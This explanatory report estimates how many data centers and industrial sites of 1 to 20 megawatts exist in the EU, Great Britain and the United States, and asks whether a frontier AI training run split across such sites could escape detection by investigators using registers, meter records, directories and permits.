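# Could AI training hide among ordinary data centers and industrial buildings? Counts, load signatures and base rates

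## What it means to hide a training run among ordinary electricity users

A dispersed training run is a single AI training run whose chips are spread across several separate sites. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and for the largest models it occupies tens of thousands of chips or more for months. In one place, those chips draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and the site is hard to miss because of its large grid connection, cooling plant and permit records. If the owner divides the same chips among sites of 1 to 20 megawatts, each site resembles the many existing data centers, cryptocurrency mines and factories.

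Hiding a training run matters for regulation because several legal frameworks attach duties to models that took more than a set amount of computing to train, and such duties are hard to enforce on computers that nobody can find. One way around the rules is to split a run into smaller workloads at different cloud providers so that no single workload looks large, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call "compute structuring" in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. How well dispersal hides a run depends on the size of the background population, meaning all the facilities in a region that draw 1 to 20 megawatts and have no part in the run, and on whether any observation, from a meter reading to a floor plan, distinguishes the training sites from the rest. Even a good test can wrongly flag many sites if it has to cover thousands of buildings.

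### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and what uses them

Power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the amount it uses. A site that draws a steady 5 MW uses 120 MWh in a day and 43,800 MWh in a year. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 MW with the supply of about 80,000 households, so 1 MW would supply about 800 households and 20 MW about 16,000.

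Installed IT power is the most power that a site's computing equipment is designed to use. Average draw is the electricity used in a year divided by 8,760 hours. It is usually well below installed IT power, because servers are partly idle and operators build ahead of demand. A data center with 10 MW of installed IT power may have an average draw of 5 MW. The gap can be wider for a short training run. A site that draws 5 MW for 100 days and then shuts down uses 12,000 MWh that year, an average draw of 1.4 MW, so it would fall in a different size class in a search by annual consumption than in a search by installed IT power.

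Facilities that draw between 1 and 20 MW include halls that rent space to other firms' servers, banks' own data centers, bitcoin mines, foundries, food plants, large hospitals and university campuses. Some openly conducted AI training also falls in this range. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that the open research project Marin began in August 2026, with a planned length of about three months. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks, each a cabinet of 72 chips, for a total of about 2.7×10^24 operations. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies roughly 0.2 MW per rack with overheads, so the run needs about 2 MW. A developer can therefore train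 a model of this size in one modest building, without splitting the work across sites.

### How separate sites can train one model

Large models are normally trained synchronously. Many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process their own share of a batch of text. Each group uses its share to compute a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry per parameter. The groups exchange and average their gradients, apply the same update to every copy, and only then start the next batch. This is called data parallelism; engineers also split the model itself across the chips within each group. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the result as a sequence of global barriers, in which no step ends until every participant has finished, so one slow or broken device stalls the run. Meta's Llama 3 405B, trained on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions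 in 54 days. Because the chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, their electricity use also follows a rhythm.

Exchanging gradients ties the chips to one place, because a gradient is about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that with a model of 671 billion parameters and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Business connections are faster but still far too slow for this style of training. At 10 gigabits per second, the largest model whose gradients could be sent in under a second has about 560 million parameters.

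An owner with enough money can still train synchronously across sites by laying or leasing dedicated fiber between them. NVIDIA tested this with a 340-billion-parameter model, first in one data center with 3,072 chips and then in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, with about 1,500 chips in each. The split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed.

Low-communication training changes the algorithm instead. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the accumulated change. The sites average these changes and continue from the updated model. The DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut traffic by a factor of up to 500 with a small reduction in quality. Later methods also shrink each message by sending only the largest changes, rounding them to a few bits, or both. Each site stores what it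 left out and adds it to later messages. These methods are not mathematically equivalent to synchronous training. The copies diverge between exchanges, and this reduces quality more as the number of sites grows.

### How many sites a large run needs

Suppose a developer wants to spend 10^26 operations in 100 days. The chips must perform about 1.16×10^19 useful operations per second over those 8.64 million seconds. An H100, the NVIDIA chip that dominated training in 2023 and 2024, performs about 4×10^14 in practice, or some 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run needs about 29,000 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including the chip's share of servers, network and cooling, they draw about 40 MW, which is equivalent to eight sites of 5 MW. Over the 100 days they use about 97,000 MWh. A run with ten times the compute in the same time needs about 290,000 chips, 400 MW and some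 80 sites.

The power figure is sound. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 200,000 H100s need 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts each. The speed is less certain. The post assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's rated speed. Epoch AI's planned 10-gigawatt run on GB200 racks would get a similar amount of computation per megawatt. Marin, which had ten staff and had to write part of its own communication software, gets much less from the same type of rack.

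| Basis of the estimate | Power for 10^26 operations in 100 days | Sites of 5 MW | Sites for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit arithmetic (the example above) | 40 MW | 8 | 80 |
| H100s, 8-bit arithmetic, from *My picture of the present in AI* | 21 MW | 4 | 40 |
| GB200 racks, as planned by Epoch AI | 20 MW | 4 | 40 |
| GB200 racks, at the Marin run's planned pace | about 70 MW | 15 | 150 |

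These figures leave out the losses from dispersal, which could be large. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of six. If each site counts as one node, making up for the loss would raise the eight sites in the example to about twelve and, on the same curve, the 80 sites to around 200. The estimate for 80 sites extrapolates far beyond a result from eight nodes, and newer methods may lose less. Any loss would still help investigators by giving them more sites to find.

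A run of 10^26 operations is no longer at the frontier. The largest run of known size in Epoch AI's database, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26, which would fill 40 sites of 5 MW under the example's assumptions. Good figures for 2026 models are scarce, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took around 10^27, which matches the long-run trend of about fivefold growth a year. The 80-site case is therefore the better guide to what hiding a frontier run would have involved in early 2026. If the trend holds, the number of sites needed will keep rising even as chips improve.

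### How far dispersed training has got

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over ordinary internet links, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8×10^23 operations, some 200 times less than the sizing example. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, and they could join or leave freely. In each round, they computed independently for 20 minutes, or 30 training steps, and then exchanged data for 70 seconds on average. They sent 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits, over links with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second.

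The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, so the network hardly held them up, but that figure doesn't measure how much the model learned per operation. The evidence for that is a benchmark comparison. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues note that the data and training recipes differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dispersing the training. A full round at the minimum hardware used 160 chips, which together probably drew less than half a megawatt, and no participant needed a site close to 5 MW.

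In a newer, smaller run, the Agora project used 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, which is about 2.6×10^22 operations. Avraham and colleagues put its efficiency at 63% of a centralized baseline. Training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, but in late 2025 they were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, because volunteers and small firms would have to pool an enormous number of chips. A government or company that already owned enough chips would not need to pool them. Epoch AI is fairly optimistic that bandwidth will not be the limit.

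At the other end of the scale, Epoch AI's design study examined whether 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, could act as one 10-gigawatt cluster and perform 5×10^28 operations in about 100 days. Training would be synchronous, with each batch taking about five seconds to process, so the sites would have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second to limit lost time to 5%. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Most of the remaining time goes to moving the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model, which requires links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

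The study makes a strong case that distance would not stop a wealthy developer, though nobody has built the system it describes. It offers little evidence about hiding, because each of its sites would be a conspicuous industrial project. A concealed run would have one owner, as in Epoch AI's plan, but its sites would be closer in size to Marin's. The closest example is NVIDIA's two-site test, in which each site drew about 2 MW if the chips were H100-class. No published run has scaled from two such sites to 80.

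### Reasons to disperse, and other ways to look

Developers can have ordinary reasons to link data centers in several places, so dispersal alone is weak evidence of concealment. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google already used more than one data center for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Limited grid capacity is one reason to do this. Epoch AI points out that few places can supply several gigawatts, while many have a few hundred megawatts to spare, and that requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process. Utilities may also prefer smaller contracts in separate regions, because they could more easily find another customer if a tenant failed. But these pressures lead to sites of hundreds of megawatts, so they explain a handful of large sites much better than 80 small ones.

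A training run also leaves evidence besides its electricity use. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears about dispersed training are overstated. They say that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier run, that governments could follow those companies' chip purchases, and that cloud providers know which customers rent a lot of computing. They add that laying fiber between sites would require visible construction. Low-communication methods weaken the fiber argument, although so far only at the scale of Covenant-72B. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through graded attempts at tasks, weakens it further, because sites can generate the attempts with little contact. The argument about chips still holds when training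 is dispersed, because somebody has to obtain 29,000 H100s however many buildings house them. Evidence from power use is therefore most useful where the purchase records are missing or false.

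## Official registers and meter records: data centers in the European Union and Great Britain

Where chip purchases cannot be reliably traced, a search by electricity use has to start with a list of buildings that could hold the chips. Two European authorities have compiled such lists of data centers, for reasons unrelated to AI training. The European Union requires operators to declare their sites under its energy efficiency policy. In Great Britain, government statisticians compiled their own list and used electricity meter records to measure the data centers' consumption and sometimes to find them.

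### What operators must declare in the EU

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report on each one every year. The report gives the site's name, owner, location, type, floor area and installed IT power, and the electricity used by the whole building and by the IT equipment. It also covers water, waste heat and network traffic. The 5 MW sites in the earlier sizing example are ten times the threshold, so their operator would have to report every one of them or break the law. Reports are due on May 15 and cover the previous calendar year, so a run from January to April 2025 would first appear in a May 2026 report, about a year after it ended.

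The first round of reports covered 2023. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), 770 data centers reported out of an estimated 2,199, or 35%. Participation ranged from 73% in Germany to 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden, and six countries supplied no usable figures. Of the 770 sites, 698 appear in the breakdown by size:

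| Installed IT power | Sites that reported | Share of the 698 | In proportion, out of 2,199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 101 | 14% | 318 |
| 500 kW–1 MW | 140 | 20% | 441 |
| 1–2 MW | 185 | 27% | 583 |
| 2–10 MW | 217 | 31% | 684 |
| Above 10 MW | 55 | 8% | 173 |

### From 770 reports to a population

The two size classes between 1 and 10 MW contain 402 sites, or 57.6% of those with a stated size. If the data centers that did not report resemble those that did, the EU has about 1,270 sites in this range. The background population extends to 20 MW, so it also includes some of the 173 sites in the top class. Eight training sites of 5 MW would be enough for the run of 10^26 operations in the sizing example. Added to 1,270 ordinary data centers, they would make up about one site in 160. The 80 sites for a run ten times larger would make up about one in 17.

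Those odds depend on an extrapolation from about a third of the sites. Any downward bias from small German server rooms is small, even though Germany supplied 335 of the 770 reports and its national law applies from 300 kW. The total is about 1,310 when the share of sites between 1 and 10 MW is calculated separately for each of the eleven countries with at least ten sites of known size, and the pooled share is used for the rest.

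The figure of 2,199 is less reliable. The consultants who prepared the Commission's assessment took it largely from Data Center Map, a directory where operators voluntarily list their sites, and adjusted it with information from national associations. It includes an unknown number of sites below 500 kW, which most countries do not require to report. If all 2,199 were above that threshold, the same data would imply about 1,480 sites of 1 to 10 MW. The directory also omits some sites, probably most often enterprise data centers, which organizations run for their own use and have little reason to advertise. These made up 29% of the sites that reported. Eunews (2026) found almost 2,800 EU data centers in the directory in August 2026, which would raise the estimate to about 1,600. The increase must reflect both new construction and better listing.

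Electricity use provides a rough check on the estimate of 1,270. The reporting sites used 19.8 GWh each on average, or about 15 TWh for all 770. A separate European Commission article (2025) puts EU data centers' 2024 consumption at 70 TWh. Allowing for the one-year difference between the figures, about a third of the listed sites used only about a fifth of the electricity. If the other 1,429 sites used all the rest, each would draw 4.4 MW on average, almost twice as much as the sites that reported. The sites that did not report may be larger, in which case more of them exceed 10 MW and the estimate is too high. It is also possible that much of the electricity goes to data centers that are on no list, which would make the estimate too low. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given how the directory works, but we cannot tell from these data which is correct.

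Operators had ordinary reasons for not reporting. The scheme was new, some operators filed late or had trouble uploading many sites at once, and those who rent out space often lack their tenants' data. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* adds that the foundation's staff know of no consequences for operators who don't report. Absence from the register is therefore weak evidence of concealed training. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable an observation is at a training site than at an ordinary one. If every concealed site stays off the register, the likelihood ratio of absence is only about 1.5, because 65% of ordinary data centers are absent too. In Germany, where 27% are absent, it would be 3.7. With full participation, absence would be strong evidence, provided that investigators had some other way to learn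 that the site existed.

### Installed power and electricity actually used

The median site in the EU data has 1,287 kW of installed IT power and uses 7.98 GWh a year, an average draw of 0.91 MW including cooling and other overheads. The median for IT equipment alone is 5.38 GWh a year, or 0.61 MW, slightly under half of the median installed power. These medians may come from different sites, but the German averages give a similar ratio of 41%, with 2.93 MW installed and 1.20 MW drawn by the IT equipment.

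A count by installed power therefore gives a larger background population than a count by consumption. Almost two-thirds of the sites with a stated size have more than 1 MW installed, but fewer than half of the reporting sites draw as much as 1 MW on average. An investigator searching utility bills for sites that use 1 to 20 MW year-round will have fewer ordinary data centers to rule out than the size table suggests.

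The gap could also help identify training sites. Chips in a training run work near their limit for months, so a training site should use far more of its installed power than the typical data center does. The consultants calculated a similar measure, full-load hours, which is the number of hours a site would have to run at full power to use its electricity for the year. They treated values outside an expected range, typically below 50 or above 8,760 hours, as unreliable. On this measure 183 sites failed, more than on any of the other three ratios they checked. The dataset's average installed power of 17 MW is also hard to reconcile with its average draw of 2.3 MW, and probably reflects outliers or operators who entered the wrong unit.

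With so many errors, a truly unusual site would be hard to notice, and the limit of 8,760 full-load hours might even remove it. If the energy figure includes cooling, a site that ran its computers at full power all year with 30% overhead would report about 11,400 hours, and a reviewer applying the limit would discard an accurate entry. Annual totals can also hide a short run. A site that worked at full power for 100 days and then shut down would have 2,400 hours before overheads, about what a new or half-empty data center might report.

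### The second round, and who can see the data

The second round of reporting, in 2025, covered 2024. According to *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), by the data center research firm Uptime Intelligence, worries about confidentiality compromised the round. Many data centers are missing even from the figures for the Netherlands, where the government is relatively open and was the first to publish. Uptime Intelligence's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counts 104 Dutch data centers in the second round, 24 more than in the first. The country has 184 data centers according to the national trade association, 194 according to the directory Data Center Map and 289 according to Cloudscene, another directory. The 104 reports therefore cover between 36% and 57% of Dutch data centers.

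Many of the reports also omitted energy use, the figure that matters most here. In the Netherlands, 27% of sites did not report it, and they held 48% of the reported floor space. These sites were on average about two and a half times as large as those that did report it. The published consumption data therefore cover smaller buildings better than larger ones, at least in the Netherlands.

People outside government mostly cannot see even the completed reports. The European Commission publishes the data as aggregates on a public dashboard, and under its rules it withholds figures for any group with fewer than three sites. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists asked all 27 member states for the full set of indicators under freedom of information laws. They describe a "wall of silence" and have taken the matter to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention,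 a treaty on access to environmental information. National authorities and the Commission hold the site-level records, so an official investigation could use them, but an independent researcher could not easily check its conclusions.

The European Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centers in September 2026 (ManagEnergy, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). It expects the first public labels for individual sites above 500 kW in 2027, after the European Parliament and the Council have had two months to examine the rules (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). The labels would give outsiders an official list of named data centers, even if they showed only efficiency ratings.

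The European Commission's March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would drop the network traffic indicators because some operators had difficulty reporting them and the labels would not use them. These indicators are among the few items in the register that help show whether a site exchanges large amounts of data with others. Losing them would matter most for detecting synchronous training over dedicated fiber. Low-communication methods send so much less data that an annual traffic total probably would not reveal them.

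### Matching British meters to data centers

The British statistics are based on electricity meter records rather than reports filed by operators. *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020 – 2024* (Shah, 2026) describes how government statisticians built the estimates. They started with an internal government dataset of colocation facilities, where tenants install their own servers in rented space. They checked and extended it using operators' websites and industry directories, and added sites they found through the meter records. Then they matched electricity meters to the data centers by hand.

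The final list had 259 sites, and the statisticians found meters for 242 of them. Those 242 sites used 4.5 TWh from the grid in 2024, or 2% of all electricity consumption in Great Britain. Their average draw was about 2.1 MW per site. The list covers colocation facilities, managed hosting, and the very large data centers of cloud companies, but not enterprise data centers. The consumption figure excludes electricity that sites generate themselves.

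Power draw probably varies among British data centers in much the same way as in the EU, where the mean is 2.3 MW and the median 0.9 MW. If Britain had the EU's mix of sizes, about 150 of its 259 sites would have between 1 and 10 MW installed. Eight training sites would then be about one in 20 of that group, compared with one in 160 in the EU, so a single country offers much less cover among commercial data centers than the whole EU does.

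National totals would be less help for a run of that size. The eight sites in the sizing example use about 97,000 MWh over 100 days, which is 2% of what British data centers used in 2024. Consumption at the listed sites grew by 1.3 TWh between 2020 and 2024, or about 0.3 TWh a year, so the extra demand would be indistinguishable from ordinary growth. An 80-site run would use 0.97 TWh, about three years of growth. If its sites were on the list, statisticians would almost certainly notice the jump, though they might at first attribute it to a construction boom. They would also see it late, since the figures for 2024 came out in June 2026 and Shah expects those for 2025 in 2027.

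### Data centers that the meters revealed

One step in the British method is similar to the search an investigator would have to do. The statisticians looked into meters that they suspected belonged to data centers, based on address and consumption, and found sites to add to their list. They used the same meter-level records that feed the regional electricity statistics, and needed no sensors or cooperation from the operators. Ordinary records can therefore, at least sometimes, reveal a data center that is missing from a government's dataset.

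Shah does not report how many data centers the team found through suspicious meters or how many meters it examined, so the method has no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate. Shah notes that the name of the data center or its operator in the meter's address can be crucial for a match, because many addresses lack a building number. A concealed site might not provide such a name, and investigators would then have to judge the meter by its consumption. A steady draw of 5 MW is hard to explain at an address with a small office or a storage unit, but much easier to explain at a large industrial plant.

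The method also finds data centers regardless of what they compute, so consumption records are better at exposing an undeclared data center than undeclared training inside a declared one. If a training cluster occupied part of a known colocation facility, the meter would belong to a building already expected to use a lot of power, and the statisticians would have no reason to investigate.

Automating the search would take less work, but a comparison in Shah's article shows that it can miss much of the electricity. An older set of official statistics identifies data centers from the tax authority's classification of business properties and matches them to meters with an algorithm. For England and Wales in 2023, it gives a total of 2.6 TWh, more than a third below the 4.1 TWh found by the manual method, although both use the same meter records. Shah attributes the gap to mundane problems. A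 campus with several entrances may have several addresses, sources contradict each other, and the name on a meter may belong to a previous operator. Failing to match a few very large sites can distort the total. Manual work solved much of this, but Shah says it was feasible only because data centers are such a small part of all business premises. An investigator with thousands of suspicious meters could not check each one as carefully.

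### Why capacity and meters disagree

The National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's electricity system, estimated that data centers used 7.6 TWh in 2023, based on the sites' capacity and an assumption about how much of it they use. The metered figure for that year is 4.1 TWh, about 54% of the estimate.

Part of the difference may come from enterprise data centers, which the metered figure excludes. Commercial colocation and the large cloud companies' facilities account for more than two-thirds of Europe's IT power, according to *State of European Data Centres 2026* (2026), a report by the European trade association EUDCA. If other data centers used a third of the British total, the metered figure would rise to about 6.2 TWh, leaving 1.4 TWh unexplained. Data centers missing from the list could account for some of that, although Shah expects these to be small. The EU figures suggest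 that the rest is likely due to assuming too high a rate of use, since IT equipment there draws less than half of its installed power.

For a search, the metered figure is a better guide than capacity to what an ordinary data center looks like. Judging by capacity makes a steady draw of 5 MW seem more common than it is. A site drawing that much uses more than twice the metered average of the 242 British data centers, and that average includes the very large ones.

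Counts of British sites vary almost as much as the energy estimates, from about 240 to about 450. Some of the difference comes from whether enterprise sites are included. If they made up 29% of the British total, as they do among sites that reported in the EU, adding them would raise the list of 259 to about 365. The remaining difference could reflect different minimum sizes or different ways of counting a campus with several buildings. Dutch totals also vary, from 184 to 289. An uncertainty of more than 50% in the number of data centers makes any base rate in these countries equally uncertain, even before factories are included.

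Regulation could narrow that range for the larger commercial sites. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centers as essential services from 1 MW of rated IT load, roughly what the EU calls installed IT power. The bill as introduced set a higher threshold of 10 MW for enterprise data centers, which their owners run purely for their own purposes. A 5 MW commercial site would therefore be regulated, but an identical enterprise site would not. The EU scheme covers both from 500 kW. A developer that trains models on its own chips in its own buildings could fall into the enterprise category, which the metered statistics also leave out. The main official trace of a 5 MW site of that kind would be an electricity meter that nobody had yet linked to a data center.

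## Counts pieced together from directories, permits and floor plans: data centers in the United States

Researchers count US data centers from commercial directories, permits for backup generators and records of server sales, because the United States has nothing like the EU register or the British meter statistics. Each source misses different buildings. Combined, they suggest that roughly 900 to 3,000 US data centers fall between 1 and 20 MW. Much of the uncertainty concerns enterprise data centers, which none of the sources covers well.

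### Federal attempts at a count

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has tried several times to survey data centers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), EIA approached 50 facilities for a pilot study it reported in 2021 and received nine responses. It had focused on buildings larger than 50,000 square feet because they were the most likely to be used entirely as data centers, but some were not data centers at all. In 2024, EIA began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency mines, then stopped it under an agreement filed in a Texas federal court and promised to destroy the data.

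In March 2026, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies that operated data centers there and asked each to report on at least one site. The questions covered electricity use, energy sources, servers, cooling and the building. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) added that the pilots would ask about on-site generation, which a utility's meter records would not show. It also promised to run a second round in at least three more states, finish both rounds by September 30, and then conduct a mandatory national survey.

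EIA meant these pilots as a test of its questions. They could not have produced a count, since even full participation might have yielded as few as 196 sites. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no results published by late November. Participation may well have been low. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of data center companies replied to a Texas state agency's survey about their water use.

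The national survey has not begun. On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual form for every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT equipment. It is taking comments until January 26, 2027, and plans to collect data about 2026 later in 2027. The April letter described a compulsory survey, but the November notice leaves open whether operators would have to respond. Voltgrid News reports that EIA would publish only aggregates, under a confidentiality law. That law generally restricts the responses to statistical use, so investigators probably could not obtain individual forms.

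EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year. If each form covers one site, the agency believes there are about 1,400 data centers of 1 MW or more. There could be more buildings than that, because the survey counts a campus with shared power and cooling as one facility, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

The same article describes two other federal measures. An act that Congress passed on December 1, 2026 requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, its annual questionnaire for electric utilities. Utilities would then supply a record that does not depend on the data center's owner. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a proposal that requires utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry. The eight-site run in the sizing example draws 40 MW in total, so utilities would not have to report it even if all its chips were at one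 address.

Until such records exist, investigators can infer little from secrecy about a site, because such secrecy is common. Contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential, and developers regularly require landowners and officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026).

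### Directories joined to building footprints

*Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) has one of the fullest public counts, covering 2,132 data centers that operated in the contiguous United States between September 2023 and August 2024. The team started with a list from Baxtel, a commercial directory compiled from news reports, satellite images, operators and site audits, and left out cryptocurrency mines. They then added details from other directories, matching sites by coordinates to avoid duplicates.

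Baxtel gave the floor area of only 941 sites. To fill the gaps, the team matched addresses to OpenStreetMap's outlines of about 64 million US buildings and measured the matching outlines. This worked for 1,587 sites, and the combined sources gave a floor area for 1,929. The method can overstate a site's floor area if it counts the whole building for a tenant on one floor of an office tower. It can also understate the area of a data center with several storeys, because the outline shows the building only from above.

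A more serious limitation for a search is that every measurement starts from a listed address. The outlines help investigators measure a known data center, but the team did not use them to find unknown ones. Guidi and colleagues put their coverage at 78% of US data centers. It would be 71% if measured against the 2,990 US sites they cite from Data Center Map, the directory behind much of the EU estimate. Neither percentage accounts for sites missing from every directory.

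### From floor area to power

Baxtel also supplied the power capacity of 1,795 sites, so the researchers had to estimate it for only 337. Capacity here means the most electricity the whole facility can draw, including cooling, and is therefore somewhat larger than installed IT power. After removing outliers, the team found an average of 91.75 watts per square foot, well below the 150 watts that it cites from an industry source. The choice between these two figures changes the size of the building that an investigator should expect:

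| Power capacity | Floor area at 91.75 W per square foot | Floor area at 150 W per square foot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 10,900 sq ft | 6,700 sq ft |
| 5 MW | 54,500 sq ft | 33,300 sq ft |
| 20 MW | 218,000 sq ft | 133,000 sq ft |

At the lower density, the 50,000-square-foot minimum in EIA's earlier pilot corresponds to about 4.6 MW, so the pilot would have excluded most of the smaller sites in the background population.

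Guidi and colleagues estimated the capacity of the 337 sites that had no stated figure, using a statistical model trained on the other sites. Its inputs were floor area, climate, grid region and whether the site was a hyperscale data center, the very large type that serves the big cloud companies. Floor area carried 76% of the weight in the model's predictions and the hyperscale label 11%. The model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity and tended to underestimate it.

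Floor area is a poor guide to how much power modern AI equipment uses. At 0.2 MW per GB200 rack, the figure used earlier for the Marin run, a 5 MW site needs only about 25 racks. Even with a generous 200 square feet per rack for aisles, cooling and electrical gear, they fit in 5,000 square feet. An estimate based on average density would put that building at less than 0.5 MW, under a tenth of its true load, so a search based on floor plans would miss it. An investigator who also had the electricity bill would see the mismatch.

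### How many sites fall between 1 and 20 MW

The 2,132 sites range from 0.04 to 325 MW, with a median of 4.5 MW and a mean of 13.75 MW. A mean three times the median indicates many modest sites and a few very large ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve, often fits such data. The median and mean determine its shape. The variance of the logarithms is 2 × ln(13.75 / 4.5), or about 2.23, which gives a standard deviation of 1.49.

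On that curve, 1 MW is about one standard deviation below the median and 20 MW about one above it. About 68% of the sites, or roughly 1,460, therefore fall between 1 and 20 MW, while about 335 are smaller and 340 larger. The real distribution surely departs from a smooth curve, but only a large departure would change the order of magnitude of these counts.

Errors in the estimated capacities have a limited effect on the count, because only 337 capacities came from the model. Placing every one of them in the wrong size class would change the count by at most 16% of the total. The model leaves 23% of the variation unexplained, so its typical error is about 48% of the standard deviation of site capacity. The lognormal curve implies a standard deviation near 40 MW, so the typical error would be about 19 MW, as wide as the entire range of interest. The largest sites probably cause most of this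 error.

The count also changes little under other definitions of size. If cooling and other overheads add 30% to the IT load, about 1,440 sites have 1 to 20 MW of installed IT power. If each site's average draw is 58% of its capacity, about 1,390 sites draw 1 to 20 MW. Some small sites fall below 1 MW, but a similar number of larger ones fall below 20 MW and enter the range.

A 5 MW training site would stand out less by its size in the United States than in Europe. It would draw more than twice as much power as the average metered British data center, whereas about a third of the listed US sites would draw 5 MW or more if they ran at 58% of capacity. US directories probably omit more small sites than the EU register does, which exaggerates the difference, but the typical commercial data center still seems to be larger in the US.

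### Hyperscale sites and the top of the range

A later study by much the same team, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the largest facilities. It identified 403 hyperscale sites operating between May 2024 and April 2025, with a median capacity of 36 MW and a mean of 39.9 MW. That count is broadly consistent with the lognormal curve, which places about 340 sites above 20 MW. But the sites above 20 MW also include large colocation facilities, so the curve may underestimate the number of large sites.

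Nobody outside the operating companies knows how much of this capacity is in use. Guidi and colleagues considered shares between 48% and 70%, with 58% as the central case. In the central case, the median site uses 183 GWh a year, an average draw of 21 MW. At 66.3%, one of the higher cases, it uses 209 GWh a year, an average draw of 24 MW.

The typical hyperscale site's average draw is therefore barely above the 20 MW limit, and nearly half of the 403 sites would be below it in the central case. Virginia's 142 hyperscale sites, many of them single buildings on larger campuses, average about 17 MW. The Congressional Research Service cites a much narrower industry definition of hyperscale, which starts at 100 MW and would exclude most of these sites.

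An investigator who screened utility bills for customers drawing 1 to 20 MW would find many buildings that belong to or serve the best-known cloud companies, though their owners are easy to identify.

### Permits for backup generators

Most data centers keep large diesel generators for power cuts, and regulators commonly require air-quality permits for them. Business Insider used these permits to map more than 1,200 US data centers. This method can find sites that never advertise, including enterprise data centers, because their operators need permits too. It misses buildings with no generators or only ones below the permit thresholds.

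Training sites may be overrepresented among those omissions. A bank's data center has to stay on during a power cut, but a training run can resume from the last saved copy of its progress. An outage still wastes time and computing, but some owners might accept that risk and do without full backup. A missing permit would then be weak evidence about whether a building houses a training cluster.

The existing sites on the map are also unevenly spread. Janosov (2026), in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?*, divided the contiguous United States into 4,348 hexagonal cells of roughly 1,800 square kilometers each and found Business Insider's sites in only 194 of them. Janosov labeled a cell hyperscale if its sites together drew at least 20 MW by the high estimate of their consumption, and non-hyperscale if they drew at most 5 MW by the low estimate. After a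 statistical model classified the cases in between, 40 cells were hyperscale, 151 were not and three remained uncertain.

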